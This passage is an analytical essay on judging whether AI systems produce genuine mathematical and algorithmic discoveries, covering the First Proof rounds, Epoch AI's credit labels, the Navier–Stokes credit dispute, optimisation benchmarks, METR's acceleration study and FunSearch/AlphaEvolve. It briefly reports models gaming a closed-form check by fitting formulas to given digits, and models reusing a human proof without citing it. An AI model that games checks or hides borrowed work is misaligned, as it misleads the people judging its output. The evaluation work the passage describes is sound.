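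*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes Tao's view that contamination is a matter of degree. At one extreme, the solution is in the training data and the model reproduces it. Towards the other, the model applies or recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. A search for prior art therefore has to cover the method as well as the theorem. The method is much harder to find because it may appear in another field under another name.

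### First Proof

Mathematicians can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing models on results they have proved but not published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) did this in February with ten questions from their research. Most were lemmas, small theorems that serve as steps towards larger ones, and each had a human proof of roughly five pages or less. The 11 mathematicians posted the questions with encrypted answers, gave everyone about a week to answer them, and let models search the internet.

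These precautions did not exclude all prior work. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, a nearly identical proof already existed for the ninth question. An archived copy of the mathematician Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of a proof for the first, but the models failed to fill its gaps.

In the organisers' tests, public models answered two questions correctly, and outside groups using public models added a third. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* credits OpenAI's internal systems with five apparently correct proofs and Google's with six, one of them disputed. Together, the two companies solved about eight of the ten problems, at least partially.

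The rules excluded mathematical help from people, but nobody could enforce them. Google said there had been no human intervention. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. They also asked the model to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. None of this help amounted to a proof, but telling the model which strategies were worth retrying gave it some of what Gowers calls "nose". OpenAI's five solutions are therefore stronger evidence of the model's ability to carry out an argument than of its own judgement.

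In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran every system themselves. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and have its answers checked. Each system got one attempt at the problems and 24 hours, with no human interaction. Problem contributors had to write down beforehand what was new in their solutions and how hard they thought the problems were. Referees then graded anonymous solutions much as they would journal submissions, and commented separately on whether the ideas were new. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

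| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Length of human proofs | about 5 pages or less | up to 8 pages | up to 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Grading | informal discussion | 30 referees | 30 referees |
| Best system | 6 of 10, one disputed | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Solved by at least one system | about 8 | 7 | 10 |

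The written statements were useful on Problem 2. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz of Brown University, had recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to make a smooth Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. He changed the question so that his theorem did not apply directly. He wrote that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate its arguments. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. They reused his terminology and his labels T, B, D and H, and two never cited him, which would have brought a charge of plagiarism against a human author. But one of the three solutions also contained a construction from six triangles, which surprised the referees.

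Problem 3 went almost the opposite way. Suppose several coins each land heads with probability p, and each coin has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights are, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, at least two coins must land heads. The chance of that is 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so the condition fails for this p.

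The human authors' main idea was to connect this question with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. The conjecture is that if n numbers have a nonnegative sum and n is at least 4k, then at least a share k/n of all groups of k of them also have nonnegative sums. They then used a known partial result on the conjecture to prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One AI system reduced the problem to what was essentially a case of the same conjecture, but didn't recognise it and so missed the partial result. It still proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for a further family, p = 2/k with k at least 6, which the referees thought was new.

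Abouzaid and colleagues also report new arguments on two other problems. On Problem 5, about the long-run behaviour of a heat equation with random noise, one system's approach differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. The human team had spent four to five weeks on the problem. These cases are good evidence that models can supply ideas, because the organisers had excluded human help and the specialists knew the published methods.

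Closeness to published work still mattered a lot. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the test's organisers, said that the problems the systems left unsolved tended to be further from the literature, in subject or in proof ideas. Johannes Schmitt, whose team built the best system, said that in some cases the systems lacked one more critical and unexpected idea.

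Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The organisers also chose problems that several models had failed to solve in 30 minutes, so the set is harder than an ordinary sample of lemmas. But some questions began with "Prove that", which revealed which answer to aim for, and every question had a human solution of limited length. The test covers only the last stage of research. The organisers wrote that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

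By the third round, the best system's score had risen to nine, but First Proof (2026) found adequate citations in only four of the ten solutions from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It found them in seven solutions from ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra as a base model. A reader without specialist knowledge still cannot rely on a model's references to tell borrowed ideas from new ones.

### How Epoch AI assigns credit

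First Proof can exclude people from the work, but many solutions to open problems come from people and models working together. Epoch AI has to assign credit for such solutions in its collection of open problems. Until September 2026, it marked a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked autonomously and had unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It counted any other solution as human. To decide, it relied heavily on what the solvers said.

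Two decisions in August depended heavily on those statements. The Mathieu group M23 is a set of 10,200,960 rearrangements of 23 objects, and the problem was to find a polynomial with rational coefficients whose roots have exactly these symmetries. Huang and colleagues solved it with help from AI. One of them said that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear", and another wrote that people had made some of the most important decisions. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans.

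The next day Epoch AI marked another problem as solved by AI. The problem was to find a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, which nobody had done before. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI called its decision provisional and said it would change the label if the team reported that people had contributed significantly to the core ideas.

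A computer can check that all 222,778 pairs of rows in the matrix agree in 334 places, but it can't check who thought of the construction. In both cases people and a model had worked together, and the labels differed largely because of how the solvers described their work. Assigning credit this way favours people who make confident claims about the AI over those who admit that they cannot tell where the ideas came from. It also creates a conflict of interest when the person making the report works for the company that sells the model.

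On September 16 Epoch AI added the label "human + AI" for problems in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous. It had seen people direct models through many rounds on problems the people would probably not have solved alone. The new label describes these cases better. But Epoch AI also suggests counting them as AI solutions when an analysis needs only two categories, so a collaboration like the one on M23 could be reclassified from human to AI without new evidence about who had the ideas. That is reasonable for studying how useful AI is, but not for studying whether models have insight.

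Crediting each step separately is more informative than giving the whole result one label. *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026), which concerns maps that stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor, is unusually clear about who contributed what. GPT-6 Astra supplied the whole proof of a central proposition, including a lemma that it stated itself. The author had found a lower bound months earlier without AI, and needed it to formulate the main theorem. When asked for lower bounds, Astra didn't find this one, though it could prove it once given the statement. The idea of what to prove therefore came from the author, while Astra worked out how to prove it.

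Human ideas are easier to rule out when the prompts were mostly encouragement, as they were for the zeta zeros result.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The hardest case so far involves all three possible sources. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

**∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  with ∇ · u = 0**

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere in a finite time.

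OpenAI's proof, released on September 8, 2026, shows that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force, which solves the Millennium Prize problem as written. According to Scientific American, many experts had in mind the version without a force, and it was unclear whether the method could be extended to it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge settled that version on November 20, as Tao reported that month, with a proof that relied heavily on AI. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blowup for the Euler equations without a force. Computers can check both proofs.

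The dispute concerns the September proof. Willison writes that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related problems for almost a year, with extensive use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They built on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's approach, which uses a carefully designed force to drive the blowup. On August 15 they obtained blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force.

OpenAI started its own attempt on September 1. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones. OpenAI says it later realised the rumour was related to Alpöge and Buckmaster. Its agents had a proof by September 5, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean.

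Buckmaster says that on September 3 he heard through Alpöge that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. Live Science reports that he called the word "forced" a "bright red flag" because almost nobody else he knew of was working on that approach. He asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether the model had seen his prompts to Codex, which he had believed were private. Buckmaster says Bubeck answered no but would not say whether user data had been used to train it. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster announced the Euler result about 12 hours before OpenAI released its proof.

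OpenAI denies that it used his work. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it says his Codex prompts over the preceding two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Those two months include the August 15 breakthrough but not the earlier part of the pair's work. Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work but has apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

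OpenAI's agents could have reached the method without seeing anyone's prompts. The official statement of the problem allows an outside force, and an agent that searched its stored copy of the internet for work on forced blowup could easily have found the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster's point that few people were pursuing the approach would be strong evidence against a human rival, but it is weaker against a system that can read obscure papers as easily as famous ones.

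But the rumour was a contribution from people. A company that knows someone has probably solved a problem can infer that it is within reach and worth millions of dollars of computing. A reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argued that the hardest part of research is knowing which problems current tools can solve and which approach to try. People had already done much of that work on this problem.

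By both sides' accounts, the general line of attack came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American credits them with the approach, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for his part in it. The proof is therefore poor evidence that a model can produce a new line of attack on a famous problem, even if OpenAI's denial is entirely correct. The model may still have produced new ideas while carrying out the approach. Whether models did so is also a question for Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, since they too used models throughout.

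### What outsiders would need to see

Dates alone cannot settle a dispute of this kind. Lance Fortnow observes on the Computational Complexity blog that mathematicians have begun to use Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean verification had not finished. A time-stamp shows who had a complete proof by a given date, but that person may have got the idea from somebody else weeks earlier.

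To trace an idea, outsiders need at least the following:

- **Full transcripts**, including failed runs and every document the agents opened. For Navier–Stokes, these would show whether the agents found the forcing approach in a published paper or began with it.
- **All the prompts**, along with the choices people made between runs. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release came with the prompts.
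- **The training cutoff**, which is the date of the latest material in the training data. If the model could search, outsiders also need the date of whatever it searched. Developers should state whether they trained on users' conversations, because an unpublished idea can reach a model that way.
- **A search for prior art** by specialists who look for the key step as well as the final theorem, and who say where and when they looked.

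First Proof comes closest to this standard. Its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) provides the systems' code or prompts, their logs, the human solutions and the referees' reports. First Proof cannot publish the training data, which only the developers have. Logs can also leave out the most important moment, as Anthropic's record of the zeta result does by omitting Claude's private reasoning.

Testing an older model can sometimes make up for missing information about a newer model's training. If a model whose training ended before Buckmaster and Alpöge began their project found the same approach from published papers alone, their prompts would not have been necessary. If it failed, the result would be hard to interpret, because older models are usually weaker.

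## Testing on long-studied problems against testing on newly defined ones

Tracing an idea to its source requires logs and training dates that few developers release. A simpler test, based only on the result, is to give a model an established problem with a documented record and credit the model with an insight if it beats that record. Improvements on newly defined instances do not count.

Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, come closest to proposing this test. They argue that benchmarks should use goals that researchers already care about, so that a new best score is also an advance in the field. They don't claim that every such advance requires insight, and the advance in their own experiment probably didn't.

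The experiment used a public contest in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between June 2024 and August 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to just under three. Jin and colleagues gave the leading entry to OpenAI's o3 model, which wrote about 900 variations on it. The best one lowered the time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds. Three other models also beat the old record in shorter runs.

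This was a new result on a problem that many skilled people had worked on. But o3 set the record mainly by storing some large matrices at lower numerical precision, which is a familiar way to speed up training. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed something more ambitious, a component that would predict which words are difficult and use more computation on them. This proposal, labelled a "revolutionary idea" in its code, did not produce the record.

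### The case for each kind of problem

The best argument for testing on established problems is that past effort roughly indicates their difficulty. If specialists have tried to improve a bound for decades, they have probably found the easy improvements, as they had with the zeta zeros bound before Claude's result. The best known result is also a strong baseline that the testers did not choose. And specialists decided that the problem mattered before any model attempted it, so a developer cannot pick a trivial target and call it important afterwards.

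The usual argument for new problems starts with contamination. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark of optimisation problems, leaves out the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of cities). Models have almost certainly seen the best algorithms for it, so a good score may show only that they remember those algorithms. This is a serious objection to tests that give marks for coming close to the record. It is less serious for the proposed test, because memory can bring a model level with the record but not past it, unless somebody has already published a better result that the record-keepers missed.

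New problems have two other advantages. Anyone can write more of them, whereas an established problem stops being useful once someone proves that the record is the best possible. Everyone can also start at the same time with the same information, and the organisers can count the entrants. Mathematicians rarely publish their failures, so nobody knows how many people have failed to solve a problem open for 50 years, and it is hard to judge how surprising a new record is.

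### How the number of attempts affects a record

Suppose people have made n attempts at a problem and a machine then makes m. If all the attempts are independent and equally good, each is equally likely to be the best, so

**chance that the machine holds the record = m/(n + m)**

This also limits how much evidence a record can provide. Since even a brilliant machine would take the record at most 100 percent of the time, a record is at most (n + m)/m times as likely from a brilliant machine as from one that is no better than the people before it.

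| Earlier attempts | Machine attempts | Chance of a record if the machine is no better | Most a record can favour a better machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 99 | 1 | 1% | 100 to 1 |
| 100 | 900 | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0 | any number | 100% | not at all |

The proposed test is strongest when a machine's single attempt beats 99 serious ones, because that result is hard to attribute to luck. If the machine made 900 attempts against 100, it would usually hold the record even if its attempts were no better than the others, so the record would be weak evidence. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the developer reports the number of attempts. The last row is the case of a newly defined instance.

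Many attempts can also make up for poor quality. If ten machine attempts are worth one human attempt, then 900 of them count as 90, and the machine has a 47 percent chance of beating 100 human attempts. Trying many problems also makes a record more likely. If 100 problems have each had 99 earlier attempts, a developer that tries each problem once should expect to set one record by luck alone.

Real attempts break the assumptions behind the formula, and not all in the same direction:

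- People build on one another's work, so a human record may contain decades of improvements. It is then harder to beat than the best of n separate attempts.
- A machine often starts from the record, as o3 did. It then needs only one further improvement, so the formula understates its chances.
- Copies of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so 900 runs may be worth far fewer than 900 independent attempts.
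- Some records are already the best possible, and no number of attempts can beat them.
- A month of a specialist's work and a program that a model wrote in a minute can each count as one attempt.

The percentages are therefore not estimates for any real problem, but they show that a claim about a record should come with the number of attempts, the starting point and the number of other problems tried.

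### Four benchmarks

The benchmarks HeuriGym and *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) use problems that are new or little studied. *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses problems from the research literature, as does HorizonMath, which Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*.

| Benchmark | Problems | Baseline | Attempts per problem | Best result |
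|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 40 contest problems, new when set | about 1,000 contestants each | from 100 to about 1,000 programs in long runs | top 6.8% of contestants, on ten of the problems |
| HeuriGym | 9 little-studied problems | best published methods | up to 10 rounds of revision | 0.62, where 1 matches the baseline |
| CO-Bench | 36 long-studied problems | standard solvers and best-known results | 64 programs | above the solvers on 25 problems and the best-known results on 3 |
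| HorizonMath | 113 problems, 103 of them unsolved | published bounds, where they exist | usually 1 | 6 new solutions |

### New problems can have strong baselines

ALE-Bench takes its problems from contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, which writes a new optimisation problem for each contest. Sakana AI, which built the benchmark with AtCoder, describes a contest from December 2025. Entrants had four hours to write a program that plans production using machines that make apples and machines that make those machines. Other contests last up to two weeks. Nobody knows the best possible score, so contestants keep improving their programs until time runs out.

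Each problem in ALE-Bench was new when its contest began, but about a thousand people had worked on it by the end. The benchmark therefore has much of what makes established problems useful for the proposed test, including a strong human baseline, without the decades of waiting, but it lacks evidence that anyone needed the answers.

Imajuku and colleagues tested up to 22 models, the newest from the first half of 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini had four hours to revise its programs, and its average performance put it in the top 22 percent of contestants. Sakana AI's own agent, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on a smaller set of problems, but was much stronger in short contests than in long ones. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that writing many programs helps in short contests, because a person can explore only a few approaches in four hours, while the agent wrote about 1,000 programs.

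These contests had finished before the tests, so models might have seen the solutions. Imajuku and colleagues found no noticeable change in scores for contests held after a model's training data ended. An organiser read the 12 highest-scoring AI programs and found none that looked copied. Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), which the company updated in March 2026, covers later models.

HeuriGym uses obscure but not really new problems, such as scheduling airline crews and planning deliveries within time windows. It includes a problem only if the most-cited paper on it had fewer than 1,000 citations. HeuriGym tested nine models from late 2024 to mid-2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest.

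HeuriGym's main score combines how often a model's program gives a valid answer with how good those valid answers are compared with those of an expert's program. The score caps the quality of each answer at the expert's level, so it can show how far a model falls short of the best-known result but not whether the model has beaten it.

### Long-studied problems can have weak records

CO-Bench draws mostly on a library of problems that operations researchers have built up over more than 30 years. Sun and colleagues compared 15 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran most of their agents on OpenAI's o3-mini. They also spent about half an hour per problem choosing a standard solver and adjusting its settings. Programs written by models beat these solvers on 25 of the 36 problems but beat the best-known results on only three, so reporting only the first comparison would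 make the programs look much stronger.

The first number is also less impressive because each agent wrote 64 programs per problem. If the solver counts as one attempt, the best of those 64 would beat it 98 percent of the time, or on about 35 of 36 problems, even if the agent were no better than the solver. Counting the solver as one attempt is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the solvers contain decades of human work.

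The improvements on best-known results need checking too. The largest were about 4 and 8 percent, for packing circles and rectangles into a larger circle to cover the most area. Those test problems come from papers published in 2016 and 2018. On the travelling salesman problem, which has had far more attention, every agent scored below the standard solver. On one scheduling-like problem, assigning jobs to workers with limited capacity, the standard solver scored slightly above the "best-known" value with only ten seconds per case, so that value was probably not the true record.

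Sun and colleagues examined how one agent improved its travelling salesman program over 64 steps. It added faster data structures, more rounds of search, and simulated annealing, a standard method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. They concluded that models were good at applying established techniques but failed to produce new algorithmic ideas. The models they tested are now old, so the conclusion is better evidence that a program can score highly without new ideas than that current models can't produce them.

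### The six new solutions in HorizonMath

HorizonMath comes closer to the proposed test. Its problems come from the research literature, a program checks the answers, and most models get only one attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 13 solutions, but seven were to already solved problems that Wang and colleagues had included for calibration. The other six solutions were new, and GPT-5.4 Pro had found three of them too.

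The other companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese models with downloadable weights, solved none of the open problems. Testing only for records therefore has a practical drawback, since a test cannot rank most models if they score zero. The results don't include newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Only two of the six solutions beat a published bound. The other four are closed forms, which are exact formulas for quantities that researchers could previously only approximate. For example, a 2024 paper had left a number of about 1.77425 as an integral, and GPT-5.4 Pro wrote it exactly in terms of the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula is new, but there was no earlier one to beat, and perhaps nobody had looked for one.

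Models can also cheat on problems that ask for a closed form. The prompts give the first few digits of the answer, so a model can adjust an arbitrary formula until it fits. A language model therefore checks the answers for this and other forbidden methods. One version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave 50 answers that passed the numerical test but failed this second check.

One of the two improved bounds concerns how small an area 128 thin triangles with different slopes can cover when they overlap. AlphaEvolve set a record of 0.1148 in 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro reduced it by about 5 percent, to 0.1091. It wrote a program that tried many small shifts of the triangles and kept those that reduced the area. Wang and colleagues gave the model one attempt, plus a second to look for a larger improvement, but its program tried a great many arrangements, so even a strict limit on attempts does not fully control m in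 the formula.

The example also shows that a problem can be both long-studied and new. The question about covering area is old, but few people may have tried to improve the result for exactly 128 triangles. Likewise, *ImprovEvolve* (2026) reports records for packing 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons into a larger hexagon, and each number of hexagons has its own record.

The other improved bound is on a famous quantity, the Ramsey number R(k,k). This is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a party will include either k people who all know one another or k who are all strangers. For large k, mathematicians can prove that it is at most about c^k, and they try to make c as small as possible. The classical value of c was 4. A team of four mathematicians first got below it in 2023, another team reached 3.7992 in 2024, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 3.6961.

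The prompt contained the 2024 team's method, including the conditions that a better bound must satisfy, so this result fits the proposed test less well than it appears to. The model had to find a better function to put into the method, and its main change was to add one term to a polynomial. Although people had worked on Ramsey numbers for generations, they had had only about two years to improve this particular bound with this method. The record on an old problem can therefore reflect much less effort than the problem's age suggests.

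### Whether records are falling faster

A benchmark covers only the problems that somebody chose for it. Another test is whether entire fields are progressing faster now that researchers have these models. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), published by METR, where Cunningham and Shetty work, plots public discoveries over time and looks for a change of slope around January 2026. This approach does not require anyone to count attempts or decide who had the idea.

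The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers could exploit. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had six disclosed vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI had demonstrably found 18 of the 39. The rise was smaller for severe flaws, and smaller still for flaws that attackers had exploited.

METR thought mathematics had probably accelerated, but found this hard to measure. The number of combinatorics papers posted each month to the main preprint server almost doubled between January and July, but this doesn't measure their quality. METR also checked several well-known lists of open problems and found that AI had helped settle three of the problems in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when polynomial maps can be reversed.

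It found no clear acceleration in seven series that track improvements to algorithms:

| Series | What it measures | Recent record |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | time to train a small language model | five AI contributions, a small share of the total gain |
| CIFAR-10 | time to train an image classifier | an AI system cut the record by about 23 percent |
| Hutter Prize | compression of a fixed portion of Wikipedia | no new record since October 2023 |
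| Gurobi | speed of a commercial optimisation solver | gains of 0.6 to 13 percent a year, none credited to AI |
| MIPLIB | best solutions to a public set of optimisation problems | steady activity, no rising rate |
| Stockfish | strength of a chess engine | about 50 rating points a year, none credited to AI |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | growth in the work needed to multiply ever larger matrices | fell by only 0.0024 after 2010, all by human proofs |

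The last series is the best example of a long-studied record. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations when n is very large, where ω is the exponent. Mathematicians lowered the proven upper bound on ω from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, and have barely moved it since. AI has found better ways to multiply matrices of particular sizes, but as of August it had not lowered that bound.

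METR found the flat series puzzling, because a research group had reported in January that it had improved the best-known result on all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost. It offers four possible explanations for the differences between fields:

1. People may have spent far more on using models to find vulnerabilities.
2. Models may be better at some kinds of discovery than others.
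3. Companies may keep their improvements secret, especially improvements to AI itself.
4. Poor data may hide an acceleration in some fields.

The third is quite plausible for algorithms. OpenAI has said GPT-5.6 Sol helped make its own text generation more than 15 percent more efficient, and a gain like that might not appear in any public contest.

METR's charts may also partly reflect the difference between counting discoveries and tracking a record. If attempts are independent and equally likely to do well, the hundredth has a 1 percent chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth has a 0.1 percent chance. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 would produce only about 2.3 new records on average, so the record on a long-studied problem could look almost flat even if machines had multiplied the number of attempts by ten. A new software flaw, by contrast, adds one to the count however many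 were found before it.

AI agents collected METR's data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. METR also gathered figures on bounds in number theory and combinatorics but drew no conclusion from them, so its conclusions leave out many of the records that the proposed test would count.

The mathematical part of the study went out of date quickly. It lists the Poincaré conjecture as the only solved Millennium Prize problem, but the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were solved within four months. The Riemann hypothesis is also on two of METR's other lists, Hilbert's problems and Smale's problems. The study also predates OpenAI's October release and Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. These results greatly strengthen the case for acceleration in mathematics, but they don't show whether the seven algorithm series have sped up since August.

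## Whether AI-found algorithms contain new ideas

METR's flat series record how good the best public algorithms are, not how anyone found them. To judge whether an AI-found algorithm contains a new idea, we have to look at what the people, the model and the search each contributed.

### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of eight-digit lists, with each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists form a line. Three lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest cap set.

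FunSearch improves a program by a loop that resembles natural selection:

1. A person writes a verifier that can score any attempt, and a working program with one function left open to change.
2. The system picks a few high-scoring versions of that function from its database and puts them into a prompt, from worse to better.
3. A language model continues the sequence by writing another version.
4. A computer runs the new version. The system discards it if it crashes or breaks the rules, and otherwise gives it a score.
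5. The system adds the scored versions to the database, which it splits into separate populations so that one early success doesn't take over. It then returns to step 2, sometimes millions of times.

For cap sets, people wrote a program that went through all 6,561 lists and kept each one that did not complete a line. The model wrote only the function that decided the order in which the program considered the lists. The best version of that function produced a set of 512 lists, compared with the previous record of 496.

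AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, can rewrite whole files instead of one short function. It uses stronger models, so it needs thousands of attempts where FunSearch needed millions. A programmer still has to supply instructions based on expert knowledge, some starting code and an evaluator that scores each result, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

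*CodeEvolve* (2025) calls the models in such systems "mutation operators", after random mutation in biology. The analogy is slightly misleading, because a random change to a program nearly always breaks it, while a model proposes changes that a programmer might try. Scoring and selection can't create anything, so any new idea in the final program must come from the starting code, the instructions or the model's changes. The idea need not come from any single change, because twenty obvious edits can add up to a method that isn't obvious.

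People can also find an idea in the output that the system could not point out. The FunSearch team read one of the evolved programs for a problem related to cap sets and noticed a symmetry they had not known about. They then restricted the search to symmetric solutions and got a better bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with the number of digits.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve was mostly run in a "search mode", in which the evolving programs are themselves search methods. The model improves the method, and the method then looks for the mathematical object. Any new idea in such a case is about how to search.

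### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

This kind of search produced AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of numbers. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again for each product of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

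Saving one multiplication matters because the scheme also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so a program can use it at every level as it divides a large matrix into smaller blocks. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has six levels, and (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88, so the new scheme needs about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

Critics soon pointed to older schemes that seemed as good or better. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd had published a method that also needs 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, and in 1970 Abraham Waksman got the number down to 46. Winograd's method relies on this identity:

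**a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂**

The left side is half of an entry of the product and takes two multiplications, while the right side takes three. But a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second, so each can be computed once and used for four entries. Each of the 16 entries then needs two new multiplications, for a total of 32, and each of the four rows and four columns needs two, which adds another 16.

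Multiplied out, the right side contains b₂a₂ where the left side has a₂b₂, and b₂b₁ has to cancel b₁b₂. The order makes no difference for ordinary numbers, but it can for matrices. Winograd's and Waksman's schemes therefore fail when the entries are blocks, which rules out using them recursively. AlphaEvolve's scheme never changes the order, so Strassen's 49 is the right comparison.

A better objection is that Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor found a recursive scheme with 47 multiplications in 2022. That scheme works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which is useful in some computing but not for ordinary numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares AlphaTensor to a specialist built for this one kind of problem, and AlphaEvolve to a generalist.

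Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic improved AlphaEvolve's scheme by finding a change of coordinates that turns it into one with 48 multiplications and no complex numbers.

This result counts under the proposed test, because the problem was more than 50 years old and many people had tried to beat its documented record. But the case that it contains a new idea is fairly weak. The engineers started AlphaEvolve with a standard program that adjusts numbers little by little until they form a valid scheme, much as one trains a neural network. AlphaEvolve made several changes to the program, such as adding random noise and pushing the numbers towards exact values, and most of these changes are familiar to people who train networks. The improved program then found the 48-multiplication scheme numerically, which didn't require the model or anyone else to understand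 why 48 are enough.

### More records from cheap scores

AlphaEvolve's models do not learn during a run. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, instead used reinforcement learning to train a model on the one problem they wanted to solve. Their method favours rare high scores because only the single best answer matters, whereas normal training aims for good average performance across many questions.

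The group used an openly available model, gpt-oss-120b, and spent a few hundred dollars per problem. It reported records on almost every problem it tried, a slightly weaker claim than METR's count of five out of five. The problems included speeding up code for graphics processors, past AtCoder contests and a question of Erdős's about splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size. Erdős asked how few times the most common difference between a number in one group and a number in the other can occur. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound to 0.380924 times n, and the new method lowered it to 0.380876 times n, an improvement of about one part in 8,000.

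A gain of that size on a quantity that people have worked to improve for decades looks more like the result of persistence than of insight. The gains on graphics processors were much larger, up to a factor of two. The study reports every problem attempted, including those that produced no new record, which makes it more informative about reliability than most announcements.

Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, used no evolutionary loop. Baek tested three standard topics in operations research (OR), the mathematics of running things efficiently: how much stock to hold, which queue to serve next, and which products to offer. A model received one untuned prompt and a limited budget for running Python code. At the easier level, it was given a particular case and returned a solution. At the harder level, it was given only a description of the type of problem and rough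 ranges for the numbers, and had to return an algorithm before it was given any test cases.

GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the best method in recent papers on almost all cases, even at the harder level. This rules out the possibility that the model only adjusted an answer until it scored well on the test case. The model may still have chosen skilfully among textbook methods, as an expert consultant often would. Because the baselines come from recent papers, the best earlier result on a given case may reflect one research group's work rather than decades of competition.

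### Results that no score could guide

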